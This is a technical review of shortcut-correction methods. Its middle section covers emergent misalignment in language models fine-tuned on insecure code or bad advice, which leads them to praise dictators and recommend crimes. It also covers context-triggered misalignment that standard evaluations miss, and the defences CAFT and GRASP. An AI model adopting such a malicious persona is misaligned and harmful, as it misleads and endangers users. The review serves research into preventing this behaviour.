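Only SCE, the editor in the main comparison, worked on all three datasets. The other editors either had no effect on Camelyon17 or made the network worse. A common problem is that an editor can change a model's answer through pixel changes that are meaningless to a person. SCE makes this less likely by using a smoothed copy of the model to guide its edits. It is also designed to change one feature at a time, and when it edits the same image several times, it prevents later edits from changing the same feature again. In principle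 this lets CFKD correct several shortcuts at once, but the April 2026 study tested only one designated spurious feature per dataset.

The teacher matters just as much. On a version of Squares with a weaker shortcut, Bender and colleagues found that a person, a model trained on unbiased data, and a program given the location of the core feature could each improve the network. A teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced accuracy to chance, so adding edited images is harmful when their labels are unreliable.

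The evidence for human teachers comes mostly from easy or small tests. In the original follicle project, a person judged three rounds of 100 edits. Afterwards, the editor removed granulosa cells to turn a growing follicle into a primordial one, which suggests that the model had begun to use the right feature. The researchers had no unbiased test set, so they couldn't measure the improvement. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a teacher model trained on unbiased data is unrealistic, because anyone with such data should train the main model on them.

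Some of CFKD's benefit may come from the teacher's knowledge of the task rather than from removing the targeted shortcut. In the 2025 experiments, CFKD improved accuracy even when the spurious feature was uncorrelated with the label. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign that CFKD also corrects unknown shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the student learned from a teacher trained on better data.

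The advantage was also smaller for a network already trained on many tissue images. On symmetric Camelyon17, the researchers used UNI, a large pathology model, and trained only a new last layer. Average-group accuracy was 70.6% without correction, 73.6% with DFR and 75.2% with CFKD. A developer with access to such a model might reasonably decide that 1.6 points over DFR doesn't justify the work of generating and judging thousands of edits.

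### The effect of wrong group labels

Delzer and Bender then repeated the comparison with group labels from SpRAy, the heatmap-clustering method, but only for the five versions where SpRAy had produced usable labels. Each cell below gives average-group accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| With SpRAy labels (%) | CFKD (no labels) | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
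| Squares, symmetric | 94.5 / 88.3 | 86.8 / 75.2 | 76.1 / 39.7 | 64.2 / 49.0 | 52.1 / 5.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 91.5 / 78.0 | 90.4 / 73.8 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 68.8 / 45.2 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 79.6 / 51.2 | 57.0 / 12.6 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 54.0 / 18.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 36.2 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 77.5 / 57.5 |
| Follicles | 83.9 / 66.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 78.3 / 66.7 | 73.5 / 59.3 | 76.1 / 66.7 |

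The new labels had the worst effect on RR-ClArC. Its average-group accuracy fell by 11.7 points on Smiling and 11.0 on Follicles, where it was lower than the uncorrected network's. On asymmetric Camelyon17, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, also lower than the uncorrected network's.

Wrong labels can damage a correction by distorting the training signal, for example by giving the ClArC methods the wrong direction, or by leading the developer to choose a bad version of the corrected model. On Smiling, the second problem seems to have mattered more for RR-ClArC. Among the 20 versions with the highest validation scores, the twelfth did almost as well on test images as the best version trained with true labels. The direction was therefore good enough, but worse versions scored higher in validation because some of the images were mislabelled.

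Some of the differences between the two sets of results have causes other than wrong labels. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC gained seven points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost nine on the asymmetric one. With true labels on Follicles, the researchers chose a version of P-ClArC that scored 76.6% on the test images. Changing only how they calculated the direction would have raised this to 81.1%. Choosing a version by its results on so few validation images involves a lot of luck, so gaps of a few points between methods are weak evidence of which is better.

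### Correction with almost no exceptions and no trusted labels

DFR and Group DRO need examples from every group. The ClArC methods need at least one class that contains images both with and without the spurious feature. CFKD can work even when the small groups are empty, as Bender and colleagues showed on Squares and Smiling. However, it needs a teacher who can recognise the right answer in combinations that the dataset doesn't contain.

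Judging edited images may be easier than providing group labels, since a pathologist can say whether an edited picture shows cancer without knowing that the model relies on the hospital's colour cast. But the pathologist's answer is useful only if the edited tissue is realistic enough for the question to have a right answer. Delzer and Bender call for better ways to discover groups, choose between corrected models and reduce the need for experts. They also suggest adding Group DRO to the fine-tuning stage of the ClArC methods, though this would still require group labels.

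Correcting a model is still an unsolved problem when almost no examples break the shortcut and the developer has no group labels they can trust. If the shortcut and the intended feature always agree in the data, the correction needs outside information. A new method would have to work with a small amount of that information, tolerate mistakes in it, and let the developer check without a balanced test set whether the correction worked.

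## Keeping unwanted traits out of a language model during fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes a language model, every example in the dataset may have the same unwanted trait, so a correction method has no counterexamples to learn from. The best-known consequence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics.

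Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The models went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, since Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48.

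The insecure code alone can't explain the change, because models trained on the same code stayed aligned when the user in the training examples had asked for it as teaching material for a security class. Models trained on a second control dataset, of secure code, also stayed aligned.

### A persona that comes with the task

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) treats emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. According to the paper, the dataset's creators prompted a language model to write flawed code as if a malicious programmer were hiding the flaws, so every example contained both a task (writing insecure code) and a persona (someone who means harm). The persona plays the same role as the water behind the waterbirds, except that no training example separates the persona from the task.

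They explain the spread to other topics with a standard rule of probability:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)

The sum runs over all the personas the model can adopt. Before fine-tuning, the second factor depends on the prompt, so a child's question makes a teacher persona likely. Fine-tuning on the insecure code makes the malicious persona more likely for every prompt. If that persona gives harmful answers half the time and its probability rises from 0 to 10%, the rate of harmful answers rises from 0 to 5% on any topic.

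*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) suggests why a model would learn the persona at all. It compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Within LoRA, the rate fell from 10.4% when the addition could use only one direction per matrix to 1.3% when it could use 64. Drake and Eberstadt think a small update can't encode a separate way of writing insecure code, so training strengthens a persona the model already has. This proposed mechanism resembles simplicity bias in image networks.

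Capacity isn't the only factor, however. When they used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers.

### Other explanations

Fine-tuning does seem to erode a model's safety training, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes, but that doesn't explain why only some models become misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far each fine-tuned model's activations had moved back towards those of the model before safety training, and how far towards the malicious persona. All the safety-trained models moved back by a similar proportion, whether they were fine-tuned on secure or insecure code. Only LoRA on insecure code moved them towards the persona. The comparison is slightly circular, because Drake and Eberstadt had estimated the persona's direction from the same misaligned LoRA models.

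The harm may instead be a by-product of optimisation. Training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf found evidence for both this account and the persona account in Qwen2.5-14B. He ran the original model on identical text with the writer described as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in its activations to locate a persona. Adding the persona's main direction to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random direction of the same size produced no misaligned answers. The model was therefore capable of broad misalignment before any fine-tuning.

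But the link between the training data and the persona was weak. Nadaf measured how much the first training step raised the probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code raised it only about 7% more than the same code framed as teaching material, and harmless chat data raised it more than either. Most of the increase therefore had nothing to do with malicious intent.

Another explanation is that the models were trained for too long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports, in Nadaf's summary, that the effect largely fails to reproduce across open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, but one of their early-stopped models, Qwen3-235B, still behaved like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. Early stopping may therefore hide the problem in some models.

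The teaching frame in the control dataset may also confine the harmful persona to certain prompts instead of keeping it out. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on that dataset and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note saying that the answer was for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

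The evidence suggests that a persona is involved, at least in the Qwen models. It doesn't show that the persona accounts for most of what fine-tuning changes, which matters for the methods below.

### CAFT: removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops the model from using the unwanted concept while it trains:

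1. Find candidate directions in the model's activations, either with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many simpler features.
2. Have a person interpret the candidates and pick those that represent the unwanted concept.
3. During fine-tuning, remove each chosen direction v (scaled to length 1) from the activations h by replacing them with h − (h · v)v.
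4. After training, stop removing it and use the model normally.

This is the projection from P-ClArC, but it uses zero instead of the average and is applied only during training. Strengthening the persona then doesn't lower the training loss, so the model should learn the task some other way.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, CAFT with PCA cut misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein point out, however, that the autoencoder version needs a new autoencoder for each model and people to interpret its features.

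Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT removes more than it needs to. Fine-tuning creates an unwanted link between the persona and the task, but CAFT removes the concept itself, which the original model may use for good reasons. For example, a model that reviews code for security flaws may need to represent what an attacker would want.

In one experiment, Nadaf removed his persona directions from the activations while fine-tuning a model to give reckless financial advice. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. But the share of financial answers that followed the training data also fell, from 90.2% to zero. The two results aren't independent, because Nadaf used the same alignment score for both, and giving reckless advice is itself part of the unwanted persona. The experiment therefore can't show whether removing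 the directions also removed something the model needed for a legitimate task.

### GRASP: blocking a new link

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method called GRASP that needs no labels and leaves the original model's concepts in place. It relies on singular value decomposition, which splits the update ΔW to a weight matrix into simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to one direction u in its output. The number σ is the strength of the piece, and the strongest comes first. GRASP assumes that the strongest piece carries the unwanted trait:

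1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
2. For each weight matrix, save u₁ and v₁ from the update.
3. Throw the update away and start again from the original model.
4. Fine-tune on the same data, but before every step replace each matrix's gradient g with g − ⟨g, u₁v₁ᵀ⟩u₁v₁ᵀ.

The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two matrices and adding the results. Suppose the weight matrix is 2 × 2, with u₁ = (1, 0) and v₁ = (0, 1). Then u₁v₁ᵀ has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. If the gradient has the rows (2, 5) and (1, 3), GRASP changes them to (2, 0) and (1, 3). The top right weight keeps its original value, and the other three can change.

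This shows the difference between removing a correlation and removing a concept. Under GRASP, the model can still use the 0.7 it started with, but fine-tuning can't increase it. If CAFT removed the direction u₁ from this layer's output, the first output would be zero during training, whatever the original weights were.

The example also shows that GRASP restricts training only slightly. The top left weight can still change, so the model could learn to produce the same output in response to a different input. Testing is needed to find out whether it does.

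The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales each gradient before applying it, which can bring back some of what GRASP subtracted. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found that, across 196 weight matrices in one model, the blocked piece's average share of the update, measured by size, was 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 with GRASP, so very little came back.

### The assumptions behind GRASP

Because the persona accompanies the task in every example, the data alone cannot show which of the two is spurious. GRASP therefore uses the original model and treats whatever changes that model most as the unwanted trait. A developer who wanted to teach the persona and considered the code incidental would get the same directions from the same data.

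To show when this works, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues split the gradient from each example i into a trait part and a task part, gᵢˢ + gᵢᵀ. They treat ΔW as proportional to the sum of these gradients over N examples and make three assumptions:

- **The trait is coherent.** Every example pushes the weights along the same piece, and only the strength of the push varies: gᵢˢ = αᵢu_Sv_Sᵀ, where αᵢ is positive and averages ᾱ.
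- **The task is complex.** The task gradient is an average μ plus random noise of typical size at most τ. The average spreads roughly evenly over r directions, so its strength along any one of them is at most ‖μ‖/√r.
- **The trait is surprising.** The original model did not expect the trait to go with the task, so learning the link takes a large change: ᾱ is much greater than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√N.

Under these assumptions, they prove that

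|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N))

The left side is 1 if GRASP finds the trait's directions exactly and 0 if it misses either one completely. The middle term is interference from the task. It shrinks if the task is more complex or the trait is stronger, but more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The last term is error from random noise, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

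Suppose the dataset is so large that noise hardly matters, the trait is twice as strong as the task (‖μ‖/ᾱ = 0.5), and the task spreads over 25 directions. The left side is then at least 1 − 2 × 0.5/5 = 0.8. If the task has only one direction, the lower bound drops to zero and is uninformative. A second theorem shows that blocking the piece removes at most about 1/√r of the average task gradient, or a fifth for 25 directions.

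### Results on insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code and asked it eight general questions 100 times each. The task score is the percentage of 1,000 new coding prompts for which the model wrote vulnerable code. The original model scored 39.9%.

| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 4.0% | 93.9 |
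| CAFT with PCA | not given | 0.5% | 84.8 |
| CAFT with autoencoder | not given | 2.4% | 87.3 |
| Labelled probe, 1 epoch | 1.0% | 0.6% | 78.8 |
| Labelled probe, 2 epochs | 9.8% | 3.3% | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

After three epochs (passes through the training data), GRASP had achieved about 97% of the task-score improvement that ordinary fine-tuning made over the original model. After two, it had achieved 86% and scored slightly below CAFT with an autoencoder. Its lead over CAFT on the task therefore depends on the third epoch, and the paper doesn't say how long the CAFT models trained.

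The labelled probe also blocks part of the gradient, but it finds the direction by comparing activations on answers that a judge marked as aligned or misaligned. It worked for one epoch, then misalignment returned in the second as the model began to represent the persona in other ways.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had the same problem with a penalty on 20 internal features they had shown to control misalignment. One epoch with the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data, but misalignment gradually came back with further training. They found new features in the same layer that could also steer the model towards misalignment, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. GRASP showed no such return after three epochs, possibly because it takes its directions from the weight updates themselves and blocks one direction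 in every matrix. The model could still learn a way around it with longer training.

Pushing a model away from the persona can make it more misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while fine-tuning a smaller model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, apparently because training overcompensated for the push. This result doesn't apply directly to CAFT and GRASP, which remove a component instead of pushing against it.

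### Why the same model scores 59.1% and 4.0%

For both measures, a judge model scores each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 count as misaligned. The 4.0% figure counts only answers that also score at least 50 for coherence. The 59.1% figure has no coherence requirement and doesn't filter out answers written as computer code.

This makes a large difference because models fine-tuned on code often answer ordinary questions with code. In Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA experiments, the share of answers in prose fell from about 80% to 12% as the update's capacity grew. So most of the 59.1% is probably gibberish or irrelevant code rather than malicious advice. The two measures are nearly equal (2.5% and 2.7%) for a model that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on medical conversations, presumably because it still answered in prose.

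Gilligan-Lee and colleagues name the higher measure after Betley, but Drake and Eberstadt, as well as Nadaf, describe Betley's definition as requiring coherence. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated Betley's experiment on the same code model, they found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers and 4.8% of all answers, close to the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues reported. So the fall from 4.0% to 0.0% is the better estimate of how much misalignment GRASP removed. The fall from 59.1% to 0.0% shows that GRASP also prevented many broken answers.

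A model that gives no misaligned answers out of 800 could still have a true misalignment rate as high as about 0.4%, even if the answers were independent. These answers came from only eight questions, so the true rate could be higher.

Those questions may also miss misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. Its misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions but 22.3% when they told it to format its answers as Python strings. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't report such a test for GRASP.

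The same finding complicates a defence that needs fewer resources. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods and got the best overall results by mixing in general training examples, chosen by how differently an aligned and a misaligned model predicted them. This selection method may work better than ordinary mixing, but it needs the same test with prompts that resemble the harmful data.

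### Medical advice and political slant

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 7,049 conversations that contained subtly wrong medical advice. The task score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely answers to new medical questions follow the instructions used to create the data, so a high score means the model gives subtly bad advice. The activation methods in this table use GRASP's directions rather than directions chosen by a person.

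| Method | Misaligned, coherent answers | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 |
| Removal from activations in training | 1.3% | 2.85 |
| Removal from activations in use | 0.3% | 1.18 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 |

GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% without affecting the task score. If most of the answers to the 800 general questions were coherent, that is a drop from about 22 misaligned answers to about 4, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Removing the directions from the activations during training reduced misalignment less but improved the task score, the opposite of what the objection to CAFT implies. Removing them only when the model was in use made it refuse 65 of the 800 questions, compared with 10 for GRASP.

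The third experiment used Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model's writing on topics such as immigration and gun control a score of 1 if it leaned right, 0 if it leaned left and 0.5 if it was neutral or mixed. They also rated the substance of its financial advice from 0 to 5.

| Model | Political score | Change | Financial advice |
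|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.336 | | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

GRASP cut the political drift by more than half, and the model trained with it gave better financial advice than the one trained with ordinary fine-tuning. But both models gave worse advice than the original, and GRASP recovered only about a quarter of the lost quality. A developer who wanted good financial answers would do better not to fine-tune on this data. The experiment shows that GRASP can limit an unwanted side effect, but not that it can do so while the model learns something useful.

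### When the assumptions fail

A dataset might teach a model more than one unwanted trait, such as carelessness about safety and hostility to the user. If these traits use different directions, blocking only the strongest direction still lets the model learn the other trait. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the theory to k directions and suggest choosing k by looking for a gap in the directions' strengths. If the strengths were 10, 8, 2 and 1.5, the largest relative drop would come after the second, so GRASP would block two directions.

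The extension requires even the weakest of the k directions to stand out from the task and the noise. It also assumes that they all grow stronger or weaker together from one example to the next, which may not hold for unrelated traits. The theory identifies the space the directions span but not which direction belongs to which trait, so a developer couldn't use it to block one trait and keep another. All the experiments blocked a single piece per matrix.

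In the medical model, the strongest piece was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next. This is consistent with one dominant trait, but it doesn't show what the piece represents. Drake and Eberstadt found that the personas from code, medical, financial and sports data overlapped only partly. A direction from one dataset may therefore give little protection on another, and a mixed dataset could need several directions.

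GRASP might block a simple task that a company wants its model to learn, such as ending every answer with the same disclaimer, because the task could concentrate in one direction just as a trait does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise developers to inspect the strongest piece and judge whether it looks spurious. This inspection requires some of the human interpretation that GRASP is meant to avoid.

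If the original model already associates the trait with the task, fine-tuning has little to change, so the trait may not produce the strongest piece of the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because their theorem then doesn't imply that a spurious trait has been found. But the algorithm, GRASP, lacks this safeguard because it blocks the strongest piece of every update, whatever that piece represents. GRASP also leaves the original model unchanged along the blocked directions, so it can't correct a bias that existed before fine-tuning.

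It's unclear how often a harmful trait is the strongest part of an update. The good task score on insecure code suggests that the blocked pieces weren't essential to the task, but they could have carried something other than the harmful trait, such as a habit of answering in code. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues didn't test whether blocking a random piece, or the second strongest, would work as well. They also didn't compare GRASP with ordinary fine-tuning stopped early at the same task score.

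Nadaf tried two related methods on Qwen2.5-14B and got much weaker results. Blocking weight changes along the persona directions he had found in the activations had no effect (26.6% misaligned answers, compared with 26.7% without blocking). Blocking directions taken from the weight updates of three misaligned models, which is closer to GRASP, reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Unlike GRASP, neither method took its directions from a first run on the same data, so GRASP may still work better, but no independent team has yet reported testing it.

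## Removing a shortcut at the time of use

CFKD, GRASP and the other methods described so far change the model or its training. Many users can't do either, because they send text to a company's model and get back only an answer. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can withdraw it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

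These users can still change the text they send and decide how to combine the answers. The simplest approach is to instruct the model to avoid bias, but this depends on what the model treats as bias. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024) tested six such instructions on 27 combinations of task and model, and the best instruction reduced bias in 14 of them. The paper's own method, which rewrites the input several times with different values of the spurious feature and takes a majority vote of the answers, reduced bias in 23.

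### Answering every version of the input

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, developed this idea into a family of methods they call CTTA. Suppose a model reads short biographies and estimates the probability that each person is a paralegal rather than an attorney, and suppose it relies on the person's gender. CTTA has three steps:

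1. An editor, usually another language model, produces one version of the biography for each value of the spurious feature. Here, one version describes a man and the other a woman, and everything else stays the same.
2. The original model gives a probability for each version.
3. The user takes a weighted average of these probabilities.

The model receives both versions whichever gender the original text mentioned, so the average doesn't depend on that gender as long as the averaging weights don't. CFKD adds edited images to the training data, whereas CTTA uses its edits only to answer the current question.

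### The best predictor that ignores the shortcut

Matton and colleagues assume that only the link between the spurious feature and the label changes between training and use. A predictor is shortcut-invariant if its average error stays the same however that link changes. A model that always answers 50% meets this condition, so they look for the shortcut-invariant predictor with the lowest error. Drawing on earlier work by Makar, Packer and colleagues, in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, they identify it as:

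f*(x) = P(Y = 1 | the relevant content of x)

In the example, Y = 1 means "paralegal", and the relevant content is everything in the biography that reflects the person's job. So f* is the best estimate someone could make if they knew the training data but couldn't see the person's gender.

A model that has learned the training data perfectly gives a different answer. For a version of the text with feature value s:

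log-odds of the model's answer = log-odds of f*(x) + λ(s)

λ(s) = log [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)]

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). In the formula, the shortcut shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every text with the same feature value.

Suppose f* is 0.80 for paralegal on one biography, or odds of 4 to 1. In the training data, 90% of the paralegals and 10% of the attorneys are women. Describing the person as a woman multiplies the odds by 9, to 36 to 1, so the model outputs 0.973. Describing the person as a man divides them by 9, to 4 to 9, so it outputs 0.308.

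With equal weights, the average is 0.64. This understates the probability but still ranks biographies correctly, because the answer to each version rises with f*. Equal weights therefore give the same AUC as the best predictor. The error matters when someone uses the number itself, for example to contact only people with at least a 70% chance of being a paralegal.

The best weight for each version is the share of training texts with the same content that had that value of the feature:

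w(s) = P(s | the relevant content of x)

For the woman's version this is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for the man's. The weighted average is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80, the true probability.

| True probability | Woman's version | Man's version | Equal weights | Best weights (woman, man) | Result with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 0.64 | 0.74, 0.26 | 0.80 |
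| 0.60 | 0.931 | 0.143 | 0.54 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.692 | 0.027 | 0.36 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.20 |

The log-odds formula assumes that gender and content are unrelated among people with the same job. If the male paralegals in the training data mostly worked in criminal law, the content would be a clue to gender. The shift would then vary from text to text, and equal weights could rank biographies incorrectly.

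### Choosing weights without the training data

A user who has never seen the training data can't calculate the 0.74. Matton and colleagues estimate it from the probability that the model assigns to the text of each version, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If most paralegals in the training data were women, the model should assign a higher probability to a paralegal's biography with "she" than with "he". They divide each version's probability by the total to get the weights.

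These weights are fragile because anything that makes one version less probable also lowers its weight. If the man's version needs one extra word, and the model assigns that word a probability of 10%, the weights change from 0.74 and 0.26 to about 0.97 and 0.03. The answer then rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

Select-CTTA therefore runs three checks on a batch of unlabelled texts before it uses the model's weights:

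- **Is the shortcut strong enough to matter?** The average gap in log-odds between the two versions that differ most must be at least 0.5. In the example it is 4.4. With a gap of 0.5, equal weights would turn 0.80 into 0.797, so there would be little to gain from better weights.
- **Do the weights usually favour one version?** The median weight of any version must not exceed 0.8. A higher median suggests that the editor or the model favours one version for reasons unrelated to the label.
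- **Do the weights agree with the model's answers?** Texts that look more like paralegals' biographies should give more weight to the woman's version, as they do in the table. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

If any check fails, Select-CTTA uses equal weights. In theory, using equal weights when they aren't needed distorts only the probabilities, while bad weights can also worsen the ranking. The researchers set the three thresholds before running the checks and didn't adjust them afterwards.

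### Results on two benchmarks

Matton and colleagues tested the method on six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to tell attorneys from paralegals, and the other was to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct. Each solution ended with a sentence in which the user called it correct or incorrect, or was unsure. The second task therefore tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

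The researchers fine-tuned each model on data with a strong shortcut. For example, 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones ended with the opinion that the solution was incorrect. They reversed this pattern in the test data. They trained each model in two ways, to predict either the whole text or only the answer. They also trained reference models on balanced data. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the accuracy, averaged over the six models.

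| | Maths, whole text | Maths, answer only | Occupation, whole text | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.062 / 5.9% | 0.077 / 6.4% | 0.271 / 29.2% | 0.378 / 38.6% |
| Equal weights | 0.700 / 51.9% | 0.676 / 52.1% | 0.913 / 78.3% | 0.945 / 86.8% |
| Model's weights | 0.745 / 61.9% | 0.654 / 52.2% | 0.930 / 84.8% | 0.814 / 68.0% |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 / 59.7% | 0.676 / 52.1% | 0.930 / 84.8% | 0.945 / 86.8% |
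| Balanced training | 0.688 / 57.1% | 0.791 / 71.5% | 0.938 / 85.5% | 0.945 / 86.3% |

On occupations, Select-CTTA did about as well as balanced training. The checks were useful there because the model's own weights helped after whole-text training but lowered AUC from 0.945 to 0.814 after answer-only training. Training only on answers does not teach a model to estimate how probable the texts are.

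The maths results are weaker. Select-CTTA had a higher AUC than balanced training for the whole-text models, possibly because the model's weights act as a second prediction of the label. But a developer who could retrain would choose answer-only training on balanced data, which reached an AUC of 0.791.

With equal weights, accuracy on maths was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because "unsure" appeared in the training data on 47.5% of the correct solutions and only 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so two of the three versions pushed the model towards "correct". By the log-odds formula with equal weights, any solution with a true probability of being correct above about 13% would be rated more likely correct than not. A user who knows roughly how many solutions are correct could raise the cut-off to compensate.

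The researchers also tested the six models without any fine-tuning, which is closer to ordinary use. When the opinions were mostly misleading, Select-CTTA raised the AUC on maths from 0.113 to 0.609, compared with 0.552 for Cotta and Maddison's method. When the opinions were unrelated to correctness, it raised the AUC only from 0.549 to 0.609. Even without misleading opinions, these models were poor at judging the solutions, which removing a shortcut can't fix.

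Removing the shortcut also hurts performance if the correlation still holds. When the test data followed the same pattern as the training data, Select-CTTA lowered the whole-text models' AUC from 0.961 to 0.725 on maths and from 0.988 to 0.921 on occupations. It is therefore worth using only when users expect the correlation to change or object to the feature for another reason, such as fairness.

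### Correcting clinical answers without knowing the feature

CTTA requires the user to name the spurious feature. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) propose a correction for clinical text that works without this information. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and stated the patient's gender in the prompt. Gender is irrelevant to diagnosing these diseases, but changing the one word that stated it changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

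Their method, TGS, examines how the model's preference for "Yes" or "No" develops from layer to layer. It applies the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. The difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is the margin. TGS compares the margin at an early layer, where the model first seems to settle on an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

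- If the two layers prefer different answers, TGS changes nothing.
- If they agree and the margin has grown by more than a threshold, TGS pushes the output towards the preferred answer. This can help because the answer the model writes sometimes differs from the one its layers prefer.
- If they agree on "Yes" but the margin has not grown enough, TGS pushes towards "No".
- If they agree on "No" but the margin has not grown enough, TGS changes nothing.

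The push changes only the final scores of the two answers:

new margin = old margin + 2αe

Here e is the early margin, with its sign reversed when TGS pushes against the model's preference, and α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.5 and an early margin of 1.2, a push towards "Yes" adds 1.2 to the margin. TGS doesn't change the activations, but other methods do. In the GRASP trials, removing activation directions made the model refuse more questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, also remove components they judge non-causal from a model's internal representations.

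TGS corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because most answers were already correct, this meant roughly 400 corrections and 200 new errors among about 17,000 answers, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point. The alternatives did worse. Asking the model to reason step by step, for example, corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong.

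The share of answers that changed with the patient's gender fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall, and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. It rose by more than three percentage points for two diseases, venous insufficiency and hypertriglyceridaemia (high levels of fat in the blood). For five of the 16 diseases, including these two, TGS spoiled more answers than it corrected.

Some evidence suggests that TGS acts on the shortcut and not just on errors in general. It corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender changed, but only 4.9% of those that remained. The errors that disappeared weren't simply easier to correct, because a uniform push towards the right answer corrected both kinds at similar rates (13.7% and 14.8%).

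TGS needs access to the model's activations, so it works with open-weight models but not with a model that returns only text. It also needs some labelled examples to choose α. On a different set of notes, about drug use, the value of α that worked best for the 16 diseases made three more answers wrong than it corrected. A value twice as large corrected 42 more answers than it made wrong.

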